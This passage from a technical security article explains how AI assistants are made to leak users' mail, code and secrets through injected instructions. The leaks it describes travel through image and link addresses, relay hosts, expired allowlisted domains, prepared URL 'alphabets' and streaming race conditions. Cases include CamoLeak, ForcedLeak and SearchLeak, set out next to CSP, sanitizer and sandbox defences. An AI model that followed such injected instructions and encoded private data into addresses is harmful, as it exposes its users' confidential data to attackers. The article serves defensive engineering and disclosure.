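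The user asked Superhuman to summarise recent mail, and one unopened message contained the injection. The model put the contents of other messages into a link to the attacker's Google Form and presented it as an image. When the browser tried to load the image, Google saved the mail as a response to the form. PromptArmor extracted the full text of several sensitive emails in one answer, and parts of more than 40 emails in another test.

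Superhuman responded much faster than Microsoft had. PromptArmor reported the flaw on the evening of Friday, December 5, 2025, and Superhuman disabled the vulnerable features on Monday. It deployed its first patch the next day and more patches on December 18. PromptArmor reported further findings on January 5, 2026. Superhuman deployed the last patches on January 11, and the two companies disclosed the findings the next day.

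The route still worked in another product after it was published. In April 2026, PromptArmor reported that a malicious email could make OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent that had just gained plugins for everyday office work, send out other emails in the same way. OpenAI had fixed this by the time of disclosure on May 21, according to PromptArmor's *Codex for Everything Exfiltrates Connected Data*.

Administrators may add the same host by following a vendor's instructions. Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* explains that this assistant removes web addresses by default and that administrators should add their outside data sources as trusted. Its example is `https://docs.google.com`, which an administrator has good reason to add if the assistant needs to cite Google documents. If the same setting also lets answers load images from that host, it opens the route through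 Google Forms.

### A permitted domain that changes hands

An allowlist can become unsafe without anyone editing it. In July 2025 the security firm Noma found that the CSP for Salesforce's Agentforce, a platform for building AI agents, still permitted a Salesforce-related domain whose registration had expired. The Hacker News (2025) reports that anyone could buy the domain for as little as $5. The flaw, which Noma named ForcedLeak, had a severity score of 9.4 out of 10.

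The injection came through Web-to-Lead, a feature that turns form submissions on a company's public website into sales records. Noma put instructions in the form's description field. When an employee asked Agentforce to process the record, the assistant also looked up customer data and wrote it into an image address on the lapsed domain. Noma owned the domain by then, so the data arrived in its server logs. Willison notes that the policy listed the domain with a wildcard.

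Noma told the news site Salesforce Ben that without a way around the CSP, sending the data out "would have been impossible". The policy would have stopped this attack if Salesforce had kept paying for the domain, or had removed it from the list of allowed addresses when it stopped paying.

According to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*, Salesforce learned of the flaw on July 28, confirmed receipt on July 31 and began enforcing a list of trusted addresses for its agents on September 8. The public learned of the flaw on September 25. Salesforce also took back the domain, but that fixed only that one weakness. The new list gives Salesforce a second check on the addresses its agents produce, though someone has to maintain that list too.

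### A permitted host where anyone can publish

Google's chatbot Bard had a similar problem in 2023, soon after it gained access to users' documents and mail. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Google Bard* reports that Bard's CSP allowed images from `*.google.com` and `*.googleusercontent.com`. Those domains also host Google Apps Script, which lets anyone with an account publish a small program that others can call without signing in. Rehberger published one that copied any data in its URL into a Google document. He then used a shared document to make Bard send part of the user's conversation to that program in an image request.

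Rehberger reported the flaw on September 19, and Google confirmed a fix on October 19. The CSP had not changed and images still loaded, so he guessed that Google had started to filter data out of image addresses. Because the CSP still allowed the host, an attack that got past any such filter could use it.

Google made the same assumption about its own domains in Colab, its online notebook for running code. By 2024, Colab showed a warning page to users who clicked a link, but Embrace The Red found that links to Google's domains skipped the warning, with exceptions including Apps Script.

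A company can also allow strangers' content by listing a shared hosting service. The writing assistant Writer.com allowed `*.cloudfront.net`, where any customer of Amazon's content delivery network can get a subdomain. Willison recounts that Greshake and PromptArmor used such a subdomain in November 2023 to collect text from a user's private files. Writer first replied that it did not consider this a security issue, but the hole appeared to be closed by December 18.

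These cases show a weakness in the common advice to allow only first-party hosts (the company's own). That advice suits a small company whose domain serves only its own files. Google and Microsoft rent out space and run other people's programs on their own domains, so an attacker may control what a first-party address at either company serves.

### A proxy whose addresses became an alphabet

GitHub had anticipated most of these problems. Its pages show many images from outside sites, but its CSP permits images only from hosts that GitHub owns, so it serves the outside images through a proxy called Camo. When someone saves a page containing an outside image, GitHub replaces the image's address with one on the Camo host and attaches a cryptographic signature. Camo fetches the image only if the signature is valid. An assistant that writes a new address with private data in it can't produce a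 valid signature, so Camo refuses the request.

Legit Security's *CamoLeak* describes how a researcher got around this in June 2025. GitHub signs addresses for anyone who submits a page, so the researcher obtained one in advance for each letter and symbol, each leading to an invisible image on the researcher's server. Hidden instructions in a proposed code change then told Copilot Chat, GitHub's assistant, to spell out private text as a row of these images. The browser requested the images in order, Camo accepted every signature, and the researcher read the text from the requests.

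Copilot had the same access as its user, including to private code. The researcher extracted the description of an unpatched flaw from a private project and had Copilot search a victim's code for cloud access keys. The browser would normally have reused its stored image for a repeated letter, so the instructions added a changing number to each address. Camo evidently still accepted those addresses, so its signature didn't cover everything the browser sent.

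GitHub fixed the flaw, which scored 9.6 out of 10 for severity, by August 14. It turned off images in Copilot Chat completely.

An alphabet of prepared addresses carries much less data per request than a free address. If an attacker has prepared *N* addresses and sees *k* requests in order, those requests can encode one of *N*<sup>*k*</sup> messages, or *k* × log₂ *N* bits. With 64 addresses, each request carries 6 bits, enough for one character of a typical access key, so a 40-character key takes 40 requests. A free address with room for 1,000 such characters carries 6,000 bits, enough for 25 such keys.

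Splitting data up also makes an attack less reliable, because the agent has more chances to make a mistake. *Silent Egress* (2026) tested an agent that fetches web addresses and found that dividing a secret among several requests reduced the success rate of a single run by 73%. But a check that looks at each request separately may miss the leak, and an attacker can try again with the next email. A few bits are enough to leak a short password or the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a company plans a takeover.

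### Vetting each entry

The failures above suggest four checks for any host before it goes on the list.

1. Find out who can publish there. If customers or strangers can upload files, create forms or run programs on the host, assume that an attacker can too. A private upload area is safer than a public one, but an attacker who can read its access log still learns every address the browser requests.

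2. Find out what the host does with a request. Services that preview links, embed outside content or resize pictures often fetch an address that the caller supplies. A tester can supply the address of a company-owned server and watch that server's log for a visit. The tester should also check whether merely opening an address can save anything, and whether the host redirects. Browsers check redirects against a CSP, but other address checks may not.

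3. Find out who owns it. This means the owner of the domain and also the holder of the particular name on it. A company that closes a cloud account may release a subdomain that another customer can then claim, unless the provider reserves old names.

4. Find out when it expires. Every domain has a renewal date, and someone in the company should be responsible for it. The entry itself also needs a review date and a note of which feature needs it. Without that note, nobody will dare to remove the entry when the feature goes.

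To allow a wildcard, the developer has to answer these questions for every subdomain, including those created later. That is hardly possible for a domain such as `sharepoint.com`. The table applies the checks to one entry from the example panel and five from the cases above.

| Entry | Who can publish there | What it may do with the data | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| `static.chat.example` | The company's own developers | Return a fixed file | Permit, and protect the logs |
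| `*.teams.microsoft.com` | Microsoft | One service fetched outside addresses | Replace with exact hosts after testing each |
| `*.sharepoint.com` | Every Microsoft customer with a site | One service fetched outside addresses | Refuse |
| `docs.google.com` | Anyone with a Google account | Google Forms stores it | Refuse |
| `*.cloudfront.net` | Any customer of the service | Pass it to the customer's server or log | Refuse |
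| A lapsed company domain | Whoever buys it | Anything the buyer wants | Remove |

The second check is the hardest because a developer can't prove that a large host has no relay. Aim's researchers found one only after what Ravia calls "tedious digging" through Microsoft's services. Microsoft could have asked its own teams, but a small company that allows a Microsoft or Google host has to guess. It should refuse any host that offers many services, even if a quick test finds no relay.

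The redirect test matters because many products also check addresses with their own code. The security company Tenable found that ChatGPT's check always approved addresses on `bing.com`. The check covered only the first address, and Bing wraps its search results in links that redirect to the final site, so any site in Bing's index could get past it. A CSP that permitted Bing but not the final site would have stopped the browser from following the redirect.

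### What each remedy costs and still leaks

Blocking all images takes the least work and is the easiest fix to verify. GitHub chose it even though it had already built a proxy. Users lose charts, photographs and screenshots in answers, which hardly matters for an assistant that mainly summarises mail but would matter for one that works with slides. The policy needs `img-src 'none'`, so the panel has to draw its icons another way, such as with shapes within the page. Links can still carry data out if the user clicks them.

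Listing exact hosts takes some maintenance, because a developer has to update the policy whenever a service moves. It excludes subdomains that nobody thought about, including those of other customers. It doesn't help if a listed host is itself a relay, as `docs.google.com` appears to have been in Superhuman's policy.

A dedicated image host avoids this problem because it returns only files that the company has put there, ignores the query, and never redirects or contacts another server. If an address on that host contains private data, the data reaches only the company's own log, which the attacker can't read. The alphabet attack fails for the same reason. But the company has to copy every picture to the host before an answer can show it, and has to keep other teams from adding an upload feature later.

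Images from incoming mail or the web need a proxy, and its safety depends on when it signs an address and when it fetches the image. Reddy and Gujral recommend a proxy whose addresses contain a path, a signature and an expiry time. Their theoretical comparison rates it the same as a strict CSP. CamoLeak shows that a signature alone isn't enough, because an attacker could collect genuine Camo signatures beforehand and use them in someone else's conversation.

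A safer proxy signs addresses before the model reads any untrusted text, and only for pictures that the application has found in the retrieved material itself. It then signs nothing more for that answer. Suppose the panel answers a question about an email that contains two pictures:

```
Before the model runs:
    the application finds two pictures in the email
    it fetches both and stores the copies
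    it makes a signed address for each copy:
        tag = HMAC(key, conversation | picture | expiry)

The model reads:     the email, with "picture 1" and "picture 2"
The model writes:    an answer that mentions "picture 2"
The panel shows:     the stored copy, at its signed address
```

HMAC is a standard way of computing a short fingerprint that nobody can produce without the secret key. Because the fingerprint covers the conversation, an address signed for one user doesn't work for another. The model never writes an address, so it can't add anything to one. The proxy should also refuse requests with extra parameters, which Camo evidently accepted.

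Fetching the pictures early is as important as signing them early. An attacker could send an email with 64 tiny pictures, one for each character, and the application would sign all of them. If the proxy contacted the attacker's server only when an answer displayed a picture, the model's choice of pictures would again spell out private text. If the proxy fetches every picture early, the server receives the same 64 requests whatever the model writes, and the attacker learns only that the software has processed the email.

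That knowledge has some value to spammers, who use invisible pictures to find out which email addresses are in use. The company can avoid revealing it by fetching the pictures in every message on arrival, whether or not the assistant ever reads the message, but this uses more storage and traffic. The fetching server also needs its own limits, since it contacts web addresses that strangers choose.

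If early fetching takes too many resources, a cap on pictures per answer limits how much data each answer can leak. With five pictures and 64 prepared addresses, the choice of pictures can leak at most about 30 bits, or five characters, per answer. An attacker can still collect more over several answers.

| Remedy | Main cost | What can still leak through images |
|---|---|---|
| No images | Charts and pictures disappear from answers | Nothing |
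| Exact hosts in place of wildcards | Regular upkeep of the list | Anything, if one host is a relay |
| A dedicated image host | Copying every picture there first | Data in access logs, if outsiders can read them |
| A signed proxy that fetches on display | A proxy and careful handling of keys | A few bits per picture |
| A signed proxy that fetches before the model runs | The same, plus storage and extra traffic | That the software processed the email |

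OpenAI uses a different rule for ChatGPT, which has to open pages all over the web. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) argues that lists of trusted sites fail because trusted sites may redirect elsewhere and because strict lists produce so many warnings that people learn to click through them. ChatGPT therefore fetches an address automatically only if a separate web crawler, with no access to users' conversations, has already seen that exact address in public. Otherwise, the agent has to try another site or the user sees a warning first.

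An address that existed before the conversation is unlikely to contain the user's data. But which of these addresses the agent visits can still reveal that data, as in CamoLeak. Embrace The Red points out that any blog with 36 indexed pages already has one for each letter and digit. It suggests that the agent keep copies of pages or visit each address only once per session. A larger site could still get around these limits by having several pages for each letter.

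Embrace The Red also warned that some OpenAI developers might not use the check because they don't know about it. The Codex leak became public about three months after OpenAI's post. An address containing newly stolen mail can't have been in a public index, so Codex either didn't apply the check to that image or made an exception for Google's host.

OpenAI's rule suits the open web better than an office, where most useful addresses are private and don't appear in public crawls. Glean's *Untrusted URL monitoring* describes an alternative control for a workplace search product, which lets administrators trust links that came from the assistant's own tools, such as its document search. They can match either the full address or only the domain. With a full match, the control treats a link as untrusted if the model has added anything to it. With a domain match, one link to an attacker's site in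 a retrieved email could make the control accept every address on that site, including new ones that contain private data.

Glean's full match is therefore the better setting for an assistant that reads outside mail, although an email with many links could still supply an alphabet of links for spelling out data. Under every setting, Glean exempts some hosts, including public code libraries and `graph.microsoft.com`, because removing them would break code in the answer. A company should vet these exceptions like any other entry, and ask the vendor for the full list if the documentation gives only examples.

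## Cleaning the answer before it is displayed

A sanitizer can delete an image from an answer before the browser requests it, which works even if a permitted host is a relay. It can also remove ordinary links, which a CSP doesn't restrict. But a sanitizer is easier to get wrong than a CSP, because browser makers write and test the code that enforces a CSP, while each product's developers assemble their own sanitizer from libraries. Several of the failures below happened because correct code ran at the wrong time.

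The safe order is to parse the Markdown fully, build a restricted tree from it, check every address in the tree, and only then display the answer. The tree is a nested outline of the answer's parts, restricted to the kinds of parts the developer has chosen.

```
The model writes:       See the [supplier's terms](ADDRESS).

The parser builds:      paragraph
                            text   "See the "
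                            link   "supplier's terms", ADDRESS
                            text   "."

The sanitizer checks:   Are links permitted?
                        Is ADDRESS permitted in a link?

The client creates:     a link, or only the words "supplier's terms"
```

The client creates the page from the tree and never from the model's own text. Anything the parser doesn't recognise therefore appears as plain characters.

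### Why searching the text fails

A developer might skip the parser and search the answer for anything that looks like a link. A short search pattern can find square brackets followed by an address in parentheses. But Markdown also has reference-style links, which put the address somewhere else:

```
Ordinary link:          [terms](ADDRESS)

Reference-style link:   [terms][1]
                        (any amount of other text)
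                        [1]: ADDRESS
```

A Markdown link can be written inline, as `[text](address)`, or by reference, as `[text][ref]` with the address defined elsewhere. Both produce the same link on the page, but a pattern that matches only the inline form misses the second. EchoLeak used reference links to get past Copilot's link filter. A second pattern would catch these, but Markdown has other ways to write a link, and many versions also turn bare addresses into links. The parser has to recognise all of them to display the answer, and it turns each one into a link with an address, so a single check after parsing covers them all.

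The check and the display should use the same parser, since two parsers may read the same text differently. HTML has the same problem. *Safe DOM manipulation with the Sanitizer API*, on web.dev, warns that if a sanitizer returns its result as text, the browser has to parse it again and may get a different result.

The order of decoding and checking also matters within an address. Snyk's *Same href, different syntax* (2026) describes a flaw in Goldmark, a popular Markdown parser for Go. Goldmark refused links that began with `javascript:`, but it checked the address before decoding HTML character codes. An attacker could write part of the address as a code to pass the check, and Goldmark would then decode it into the dangerous address. Version 1.17.6 fixed the flaw (CVE-2026-5160) by decoding first.

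MathJax, a library that displays formulas, had a safety extension that used a text pattern to find a URL's scheme. If the URL had a line break in the wrong place, the pattern found no scheme and the extension let the URL through. The browser ignored the line break and ran the script in the URL when someone clicked the link. MathJax fixed this in version 4 but not in version 3, which Snyk found was still much more widely used.

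Snyk recommends putting the address into its final form, then accepting only a few schemes, such as `http`, `https` and `mailto`. A list of accepted schemes is safer than a list of forbidden ones because it also rejects addresses the check can't interpret. In a browser, the built-in URL parser can handle most of this, and the sanitizer can read the scheme and host from its result.

### What the tree should contain

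Standard Markdown also allows HTML tags, so a model can write an image or a frame directly. The security company Escape found that customer chats at two unrelated companies displayed such HTML without a sanitizer. It describes one that used react-markdown, a library that shows HTML tags as harmless text by default, but the developers had added rehype-raw, a plugin that turns the tags back into working elements.

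The library still checked the attributes that normally hold addresses. It did not check a frame's `srcdoc` attribute, because that holds an entire page rather than an address. A script in that page ran with the same access as the chat site's own code in the browser of anyone who opened the transcript. In a support chat, that could be an employee with much more access than the customer. Escape sells the testing tool that found the flaw and doesn't name either company, but developers can easily look for the same plugin in their own code.

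Removing the plugin is usually the best fix, because tables, links and code blocks don't need it. If the product does need HTML, the sanitizer has to run after the plugin. If it runs earlier, the tags are still unparsed text and it won't remove them.

Escape explains how a correct setup can go wrong later. A sanitizer that runs last also strips the output of add-ons that draw formulas or diagrams. Someone then moves it earlier until the diagrams reappear, and it ends up ahead of the plugin, where it does nothing. Each add-on also produces its own HTML. The monitoring product OneUptime ran a diagram add-on with loose security settings, which let attackers run scripts wherever the product displayed Markdown, including on public status pages (CVE-2026-32308).

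For the example panel, a reasonable set of rules would be:

| Part of the answer | Rule |
|---|---|
| Paragraphs, headings, lists, tables and code | Permit |
| Links | Permit if the address passes the check |
| Images | Permit only those that the application itself supplies |
| HTML tags | Show as text |
| Formulas and diagrams | Permit with links and HTML turned off in the add-on, or move to a sandboxed frame |

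Developers can't rely on a standard HTML sanitizer to apply the rules for links and images. Its main purpose is to stop scripts, and an image that leaks data contains no script. Nalpas (2026), writing for Google's Chrome developer site, gives sample code that permits only eight kinds of HTML element, including images and links, but doesn't restrict which hosts those images and links can point to. This code would remove an injected script but keep an image whose address contained the user's mail.

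Chrome and some other browsers now have a built-in sanitizer, which avoids parsing the HTML twice. Safari still lacked it in September 2026, according to Chrome for Developers' *Declarative partial updates* (2026), and Nalpas suggests the DOMPurify library as a fallback. In May, Intigriti (2026) highlighted a researcher's account of two ways to bypass Chrome's version, so a product that uses the built-in sanitizer still needs a CSP.

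### SearchLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot had a safeguard against HTML in answers, but it ran too late. *SearchLeak* (Varonis, 2026) describes a one-click attack on the search page of Copilot's enterprise version. Varonis, a security company, published the report on June 15, after Microsoft had fixed the flaw. The attack combined three weaknesses.

First, the search page treated text in the link that opened it as instructions for the model. The link led to a genuine Microsoft address, so phishing filters had no basis for blocking it. When the victim clicked it, Copilot searched her mailbox and wrote an answer containing an image tag. The image's address included the title of one of her emails.

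The second weakness was a timing fault. Microsoft's safeguard wrapped the answer in a code block, which makes a browser show HTML tags as text. But Copilot streams its answers, meaning that the page displays each piece as the model writes it. The safeguard ran only on the finished answer, and until then the page treated the pieces as working HTML:

```
1. Copilot streams part of the answer, including the image tag.
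2. The browser adds the image to the page and requests its address.
3. Copilot finishes the answer.
4. The safeguard turns the whole answer into plain text.
```

The email's title had left the browser at step 2. This is a race condition, an error in which the result depends on which of two events happens first.

The third weakness was that the page's CSP allowed requests to `*.bing.com`, which could act as a relay. The CSP would have blocked a direct request to an unknown server, but Bing's image search fetches a picture from any address the caller supplies, so Bing's server passed the title on to the researchers.

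Fixing any one of these weaknesses would have stopped the attack. The demonstration stole only an email's subject line, although Varonis lists calendars, salary files and acquisition plans among the data at risk. Even a subject line can be valuable, since some services put login codes there. Microsoft had written in July 2025 that it looks for variants of reported flaws, but SearchLeak still used an image, as Rehberger's Bing Chat attack had in 2023.

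Varonis advises developers to clean the answer as the page displays it and to check which permitted hosts fetch URLs for their callers. This is more useful than its advice that users inspect links before clicking, which would have helped little here because the link led to Microsoft's own site.

The published severity ratings for SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) differ. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), dated June 4, labels it "Critical" on Microsoft's own scale but scores it 6.5 out of 10 (medium) on CVSS, an industry-wide formula. The US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (high). Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026) explains that Microsoft's score accounts for the victim's click, while the database's score assumes the attack needs no user action.

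A page on the tracking site CVEfeed, also titled *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), shows that the two assessments differ only on whether a user has to act. The formula uses a factor of 0.62 if so and 0.85 if not, which accounts for the whole difference in scores. Microsoft's score fits the published attack better because the victim had to click. Microsoft lists the flaw as not exploited, and customers had nothing to install.

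### Cleaning an answer that is still arriving

The simplest way to avoid SearchLeak's timing fault is to wait for the full answer, clean it once and then display it. This works well for a two-line summary, but a long report would leave the user looking at an empty panel, so most products stream the answer instead.

Chrome for Developers' *Best practices to render streamed LLM responses* (2025) recommends checking all the text received so far whenever a new piece of the answer arrives, because a dangerous tag can be split between two pieces that look harmless separately. If the sanitizer removes anything, the page should stop displaying the answer.

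However, the sample code on that page has a gap. It runs an HTML sanitizer on the model's Markdown and then passes the new piece to a Markdown parser. The sanitizer doesn't remove an image written in Markdown because it is still plain text at that point, and the parser then turns it into an image. The sanitizer has to check the parser's output.

In that newer sample, Nalpas puts the two steps in the right order, so the parser builds the answer off screen before the sanitizer copies the permitted parts to the page. But a browser starts loading an image as soon as a script sets an image element's address, even if the element isn't on the page. Web developers have long used this behaviour to preload images. If the parser creates ordinary image elements off screen, the browser can send the request before the sanitizer runs, as in SearchLeak.

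The tree should therefore consist of plain data, and the client should create an image element only after its address has passed the check. Parsing finished HTML into a separate document with the browser's `DOMParser` is also safe, because images in such a document don't load.

The client also has to wait for the end of an address before checking it. Suppose the model has written `https://static.chat.example` so far, which is a permitted host. The next piece could be `/icons/pdf.svg`, or it could be `.outsider.example`, which would make the address point to someone else's server. Shopify's assistant, Sidekick, uses a parser that holds back unfinished Markdown to keep half-written formatting from flickering on the screen. The right time to check a link is when such a parser releases it.

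New text can also change the meaning of text that is already on the page. If a reference-style link has its address at the end of the answer, words near the top become a link only when that address arrives. TanStack, which publishes open-source web libraries, has a Markdown renderer that parses the whole answer again at each update. The client should check the whole tree again each time too:

```
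When a new piece arrives:
    add it to the text received so far
    parse all of that text into a tree of plain data
    hold back any link or image that is still incomplete
    for every address in the tree:
        put the address into its final form
        check it, and keep only the link's words if it fails
    create or update the page from the checked tree
```

For very long answers, repeating all this for each word can slow the page down. The client can instead update every few words.

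Chrome's developers are working on methods that would pass streamed HTML through the built-in sanitizer as it arrives. In September 2026 these were still behind a test setting and were expected to launch in Chrome 155, according to Chrome for Developers. Each method has a counterpart with "Unsafe" in its name that does not sanitize the HTML unless the developer supplies a sanitizer. With either kind, the client would still need the procedure above to convert the Markdown and apply its own rules to addresses.

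An answer can also appear outside the chat panel. PromptArmor tested an app for customer identity checks that blocked an answer containing a malicious image. OpenAI's log viewer, where developers look up past answers, later displayed the same answer as Markdown, and the browser requested the image. Support consoles, ticket systems, email templates and PDF exports may have the same problem. Each needs its own cleaning step, and a log viewer should show answers as plain text.

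Cleaning the answer doesn't affect requests that the assistant's tools make while the assistant works. In the *Silent Egress* experiments, checks on the assistant's output missed 95% of successful attacks because the data left through a tool and the answer looked normal.

### Choosing a rule for addresses

Removing every link is the strictest rule. Google took the narrower step of no longer displaying malicious links in tools such as Cloud Assist after the security company Tenable reported three flaws in its Gemini products, according to Hackread's *Google Patches “Gemini Trifecta” Vulnerabilities in Gemini AI Suite*. A developer who removes all links should delete the addresses as well as the formatting, because many mail and chat programs turn a bare address back into a link when someone pastes it, and some also fetch a preview.

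Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) explains that Gemini never displays images from outside addresses. Gemini also checks links with the help of Safe Browsing, Google's service for identifying dangerous sites, and replaces suspicious ones with the words "suspicious link removed". The link check helps against known phishing sites but does much less against exfiltration, because an attacker can register a new domain that no service has flagged yet.

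Checkmarx's *Exploiting Markdown Injection in AI agents* makes this objection and reports that Gemini still allowed one-click leaks through links. Checkmarx told Google on October 5, 2025. Google closed the report four days later as "Won't Fix (Infeasible)" and said the risk was not severe enough to track as a security bug.

Checkmarx also found a zero-click leak in Microsoft's Copilot Chat. In its demonstration in a development environment, instructions from an online source made the assistant display an image whose address contained a secret key. Checkmarx reported this on October 15. Microsoft replied on November 4 that it was not a vulnerability because the attack needed several non-default actions by the user, did not work reliably, and triggered warnings. Microsoft also expects programmers to review and trust the code they run.

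That last reason doesn't apply to office software, since nobody can review an email before it arrives. Microsoft's reply is therefore weak evidence of how it would treat the same leak in Outlook. Microsoft did label SearchLeak critical, although that attack needed a click. Google's reply matters more to office users, because Gemini works inside Gmail and Google Docs. Google is right that no product can keep every useful outside link and also guarantee that none carries data. But Google could still catch links whose addresses the model has just made up, as OpenAI tries to do.

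Another option is to ask the user. ChatGPT warns the user that a link is unverified and may share data from the conversation, and it displays the address. But an attacker can encode stolen text to look like the tracking codes in ordinary marketing links, and few people could tell the difference. To keep warnings rare, OpenAI shows them only for addresses that fail an automatic check.

OpenAI introduced that check in December 2023 as `url_safe`, and it took more than two years to reach its present form. Embrace The Red reports that Rehberger found ways around it and presented some of them at Black Hat Europe 2024. OpenAI tightened the check around August 2025.

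The security company Radware then got past OpenAI's restrictions with an attack it named ZombieAgent. *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* explains that OpenAI had not stopped the agent from opening addresses that differed only by a single added letter or digit. The attack spelled out private data by having the agent open one such address for each character. OpenAI responded by allowing ChatGPT to open links from emails only if they appeared in a public index or came from the user.

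In January 2026 OpenAI published a paper on its current rule, which allows only addresses that its crawler has already seen. According to Embrace The Red, ChatGPT also appears to accept any address in the user's message for the rest of that chat. If so, links in text that the user pastes without reading would count as the user's own.

| Rule | What can still leak through links | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
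| Remove every link | Nothing | Users lose citations and useful links |
| Remove suspicious links | Anything, through a new domain | Occasional removal of a good link |
| Ask the user | Anything, if the user agrees | Interruptions |
| Accept only addresses that were already public | The choice of address | A large web index, and warnings for private addresses |

An office assistant can avoid most of these drawbacks for internal documents. The model cites "source 2", and the application adds the link to the document it retrieved, as with the numbered pictures described earlier. For outside sites, the panel can apply OpenAI's rule if it has access to a web index, or show the full address and ask the user before opening it.

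### How much the choice of address can reveal

Under OpenAI's rule, the model can still leak data through its choice of approved addresses. Suppose an attacker's website has 1,000 public pages, numbered 000 to 999, and the crawler has seen them all. An injected assistant can send the login code 482915 by fetching page 482 and then page 915. Two choices in order give 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 possibilities, one for each six-digit code.

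This works only if the attacker can see which pages the assistant fetched. An attacker who owns the site can read this in its access log, but if the approved pages belong to a newspaper, only the newspaper has that log. An attacker who sees only one of the two requests learns three digits and still has 1,000 codes to try, far more than most login pages allow.

Some restrictions reduce the leak much more than others:

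| What the attacker sees | Possible messages | What this reveals about a six-digit code |
|---|---|---|
| Two fetches in order, with repeats allowed | 1,000,000 | The whole code |
| Two fetches in order, without repeats | 999,000 | The whole code, except for the 0.1% that need the same page twice |
| Two different pages, in unknown order | 499,500 | Two candidates in almost every case |
| One fetch | 1,000 | Three of the six digits |
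| Nothing | 1 | Nothing |

Refusing repeat visits, as Embrace The Red suggests, would therefore hardly help against an attacker with this many pages. Hiding the order would not hinder the attacker much either, because 1,415 pages make 1,000,405 different pairs even when order is ignored, enough to give every code its own pair.

Models can carry out such a scheme in practice. In July 2026 Willison described an attack in which researchers used Claude's web-fetching tool to extract a user's name, home city and employer through a set of alphabetical links. Anthropic told them it had already found the flaw internally. It fixed the flaw by stopping the tool from following links found on fetched pages.

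A limit on fetches per answer caps how much data can leak, but two fetches are enough to leak a login code. The assistant could instead read the crawler's saved copy of the page. The attacker's server would then receive no request while the user's data is in the conversation, so the choice of page would reveal nothing to the attacker. However, saved pages go out of date, which matters little for a supplier's terms but a great deal for a share price or a delivery status.

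## Isolating interactive content that the assistant writes

A sanitizer removes scripts, but some answers need scripts to work, such as a chart that responds to clicks, a form, a calculator or a panel from a connected tool. Developers often call each of these a widget. A sandboxed frame keeps the widget's code away from the conversation, and a CSP on the frame limits where the code can send data.

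For ordinary charts, a developer can avoid running code from the model. The model writes only the numbers and the type of chart, and the chat panel's own library draws it. Users get fewer kinds of chart this way.

### The flags on a sandboxed frame

A developer sandboxes a frame by adding the `sandbox` attribute to its tag. With no value, the attribute blocks scripts, forms and pop-ups, restricts navigation, and gives the frame an origin that matches no other page. Each flag restores one power:

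| Flag | What the frame can then do | Advice for a widget |
|---|---|---|
| `allow-scripts` | Run scripts | Needed |
| `allow-same-origin` | Keep its real origin, with that origin's cookies and storage | Only on a separate domain |
| `allow-forms` | Submit forms | Leave out, since a script can handle the input |
| `allow-popups` | Open links in new tabs or windows | Leave out, and let the panel open checked links |
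| `allow-popups-to-escape-sandbox` | Open windows that have no sandbox | Leave out |
| `allow-top-navigation` and its two narrower variants | Replace the whole page with another address | Leave out |
| `allow-downloads` | Save files to the user's machine | Only for widgets that export files |
| `allow-modals` | Show alert and print dialogs | Leave out |
| `allow-pointer-lock`, `allow-orientation-lock`, `allow-presentation` | Capture the mouse, fix the screen's rotation, cast to another screen | Leave out |
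| `allow-storage-access-by-user-activation` | Ask for cookies that the browser withholds from frames | Leave out |

CentralCSP's *sandbox* explains that a server can apply the same restrictions as the iframe `sandbox` attribute by using the CSP `sandbox` directive. The directive also works when someone opens the widget's address directly in a tab, where there is no iframe.

None of these flags limits network requests. A widget with only `allow-scripts` can't read the conversation, but if the panel gives it a delivery schedule, its script can send the schedule to any server, so the frame also needs a CSP. *Can JavaScript Escape a CSP Meta Tag Inside an Iframe?* (Willison, 2026) reports tests of a policy set in a `<meta>` tag at the top of a sandboxed frame. Scripts in the frame could not remove the policy in Chromium or Firefox, even by deleting the tag or replacing the whole document.

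A script can still try to navigate the frame to a new address with data in the query string, and the frame's own CSP doesn't check that. The parent page should block this with `frame-src`, which is meant to cover everything that loads in the frame, including later navigation. Developers should test this in each browser the product supports.

### Why vendors use a separate domain

The flags `allow-scripts` and `allow-same-origin` together undo the sandbox if the frame comes from the host page's own origin. For example, if a chart at `chat.example/chart` has both flags, the browser treats the chart and the chat panel as one origin, so the chart's script can read the conversation and the panel's stored data. The script can also remove the `sandbox` attribute from its own frame and reload the frame without the sandbox's restrictions.

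If a chart is served from a separate domain such as `widgets.example`, `allow-same-origin` gives it access only to that origin, which holds no conversations. Anthropic and OpenAI both serve widgets from separate domains, `claudeusercontent.com` and `oaiusercontent.com`. A subdomain of the main site would protect less, because sites often set cookies for a whole domain and browsers may run subdomains of one site in the same process. Willison's *How Anthropic built Artifacts* quotes Anthropic staff saying in 2024 that they relied on "full-site process isolation" to protect the user's main Claude session.

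A developer can also leave out `allow-same-origin`, which leaves the widget without a usable origin. *Sandboxes for HTML*, from the chat interface library assistant-ui, compares the two choices. A widget without an origin has no cookies, local storage or shared workers, and in practice it can read data only from servers that share it with every site. A to-do list would lose its entries when the user reloads the page. A chart that is drawn once needs none of these capabilities, so it should do without an origin.

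Widgets that share one content domain can read each other's stored data if they keep that domain's origin. *The Security Challenge of Third-Party UI* describes how ChatGPT prevents this by giving each app its own subdomain. The example panel could do the same by listing `*.widgets.example` under `frame-src`. This wildcard is safe as long as only sandboxed widgets run on its subdomains.

A separate port on the same host also makes a separate origin. The AI agent OpenClaw serves tool widgets from the port after its main one (OpenClaw, *MCP Apps*). Browsers don't separate cookies by port, though, so a separate domain is better for a product that uses cookies to sign users in. OpenClaw recommends a dedicated public origin when the main interface is reachable through a proxy.

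### One load, from the panel to the widget

ChatGPT puts one frame inside another. According to AI Engineer (2026), a developer named Barthelet noticed this while inspecting the page, and he says Claude does the same. *The Security Challenge of Third-Party UI* explains why a single frame isn't enough. If the chat panel writes a widget's HTML directly into a frame, the frame inherits the panel's CSP, which blocks the widget's scripts. If the frame loads the widget from the tool maker's server, the panel's `frame-src` has to list every tool maker's domain.

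An outer frame on the vendor's content domain avoids both problems. The panel lists only that domain, and the outer page has a policy of its own. For the example panel, a load looks like this:

```
chat.example            the panel, with the conversation
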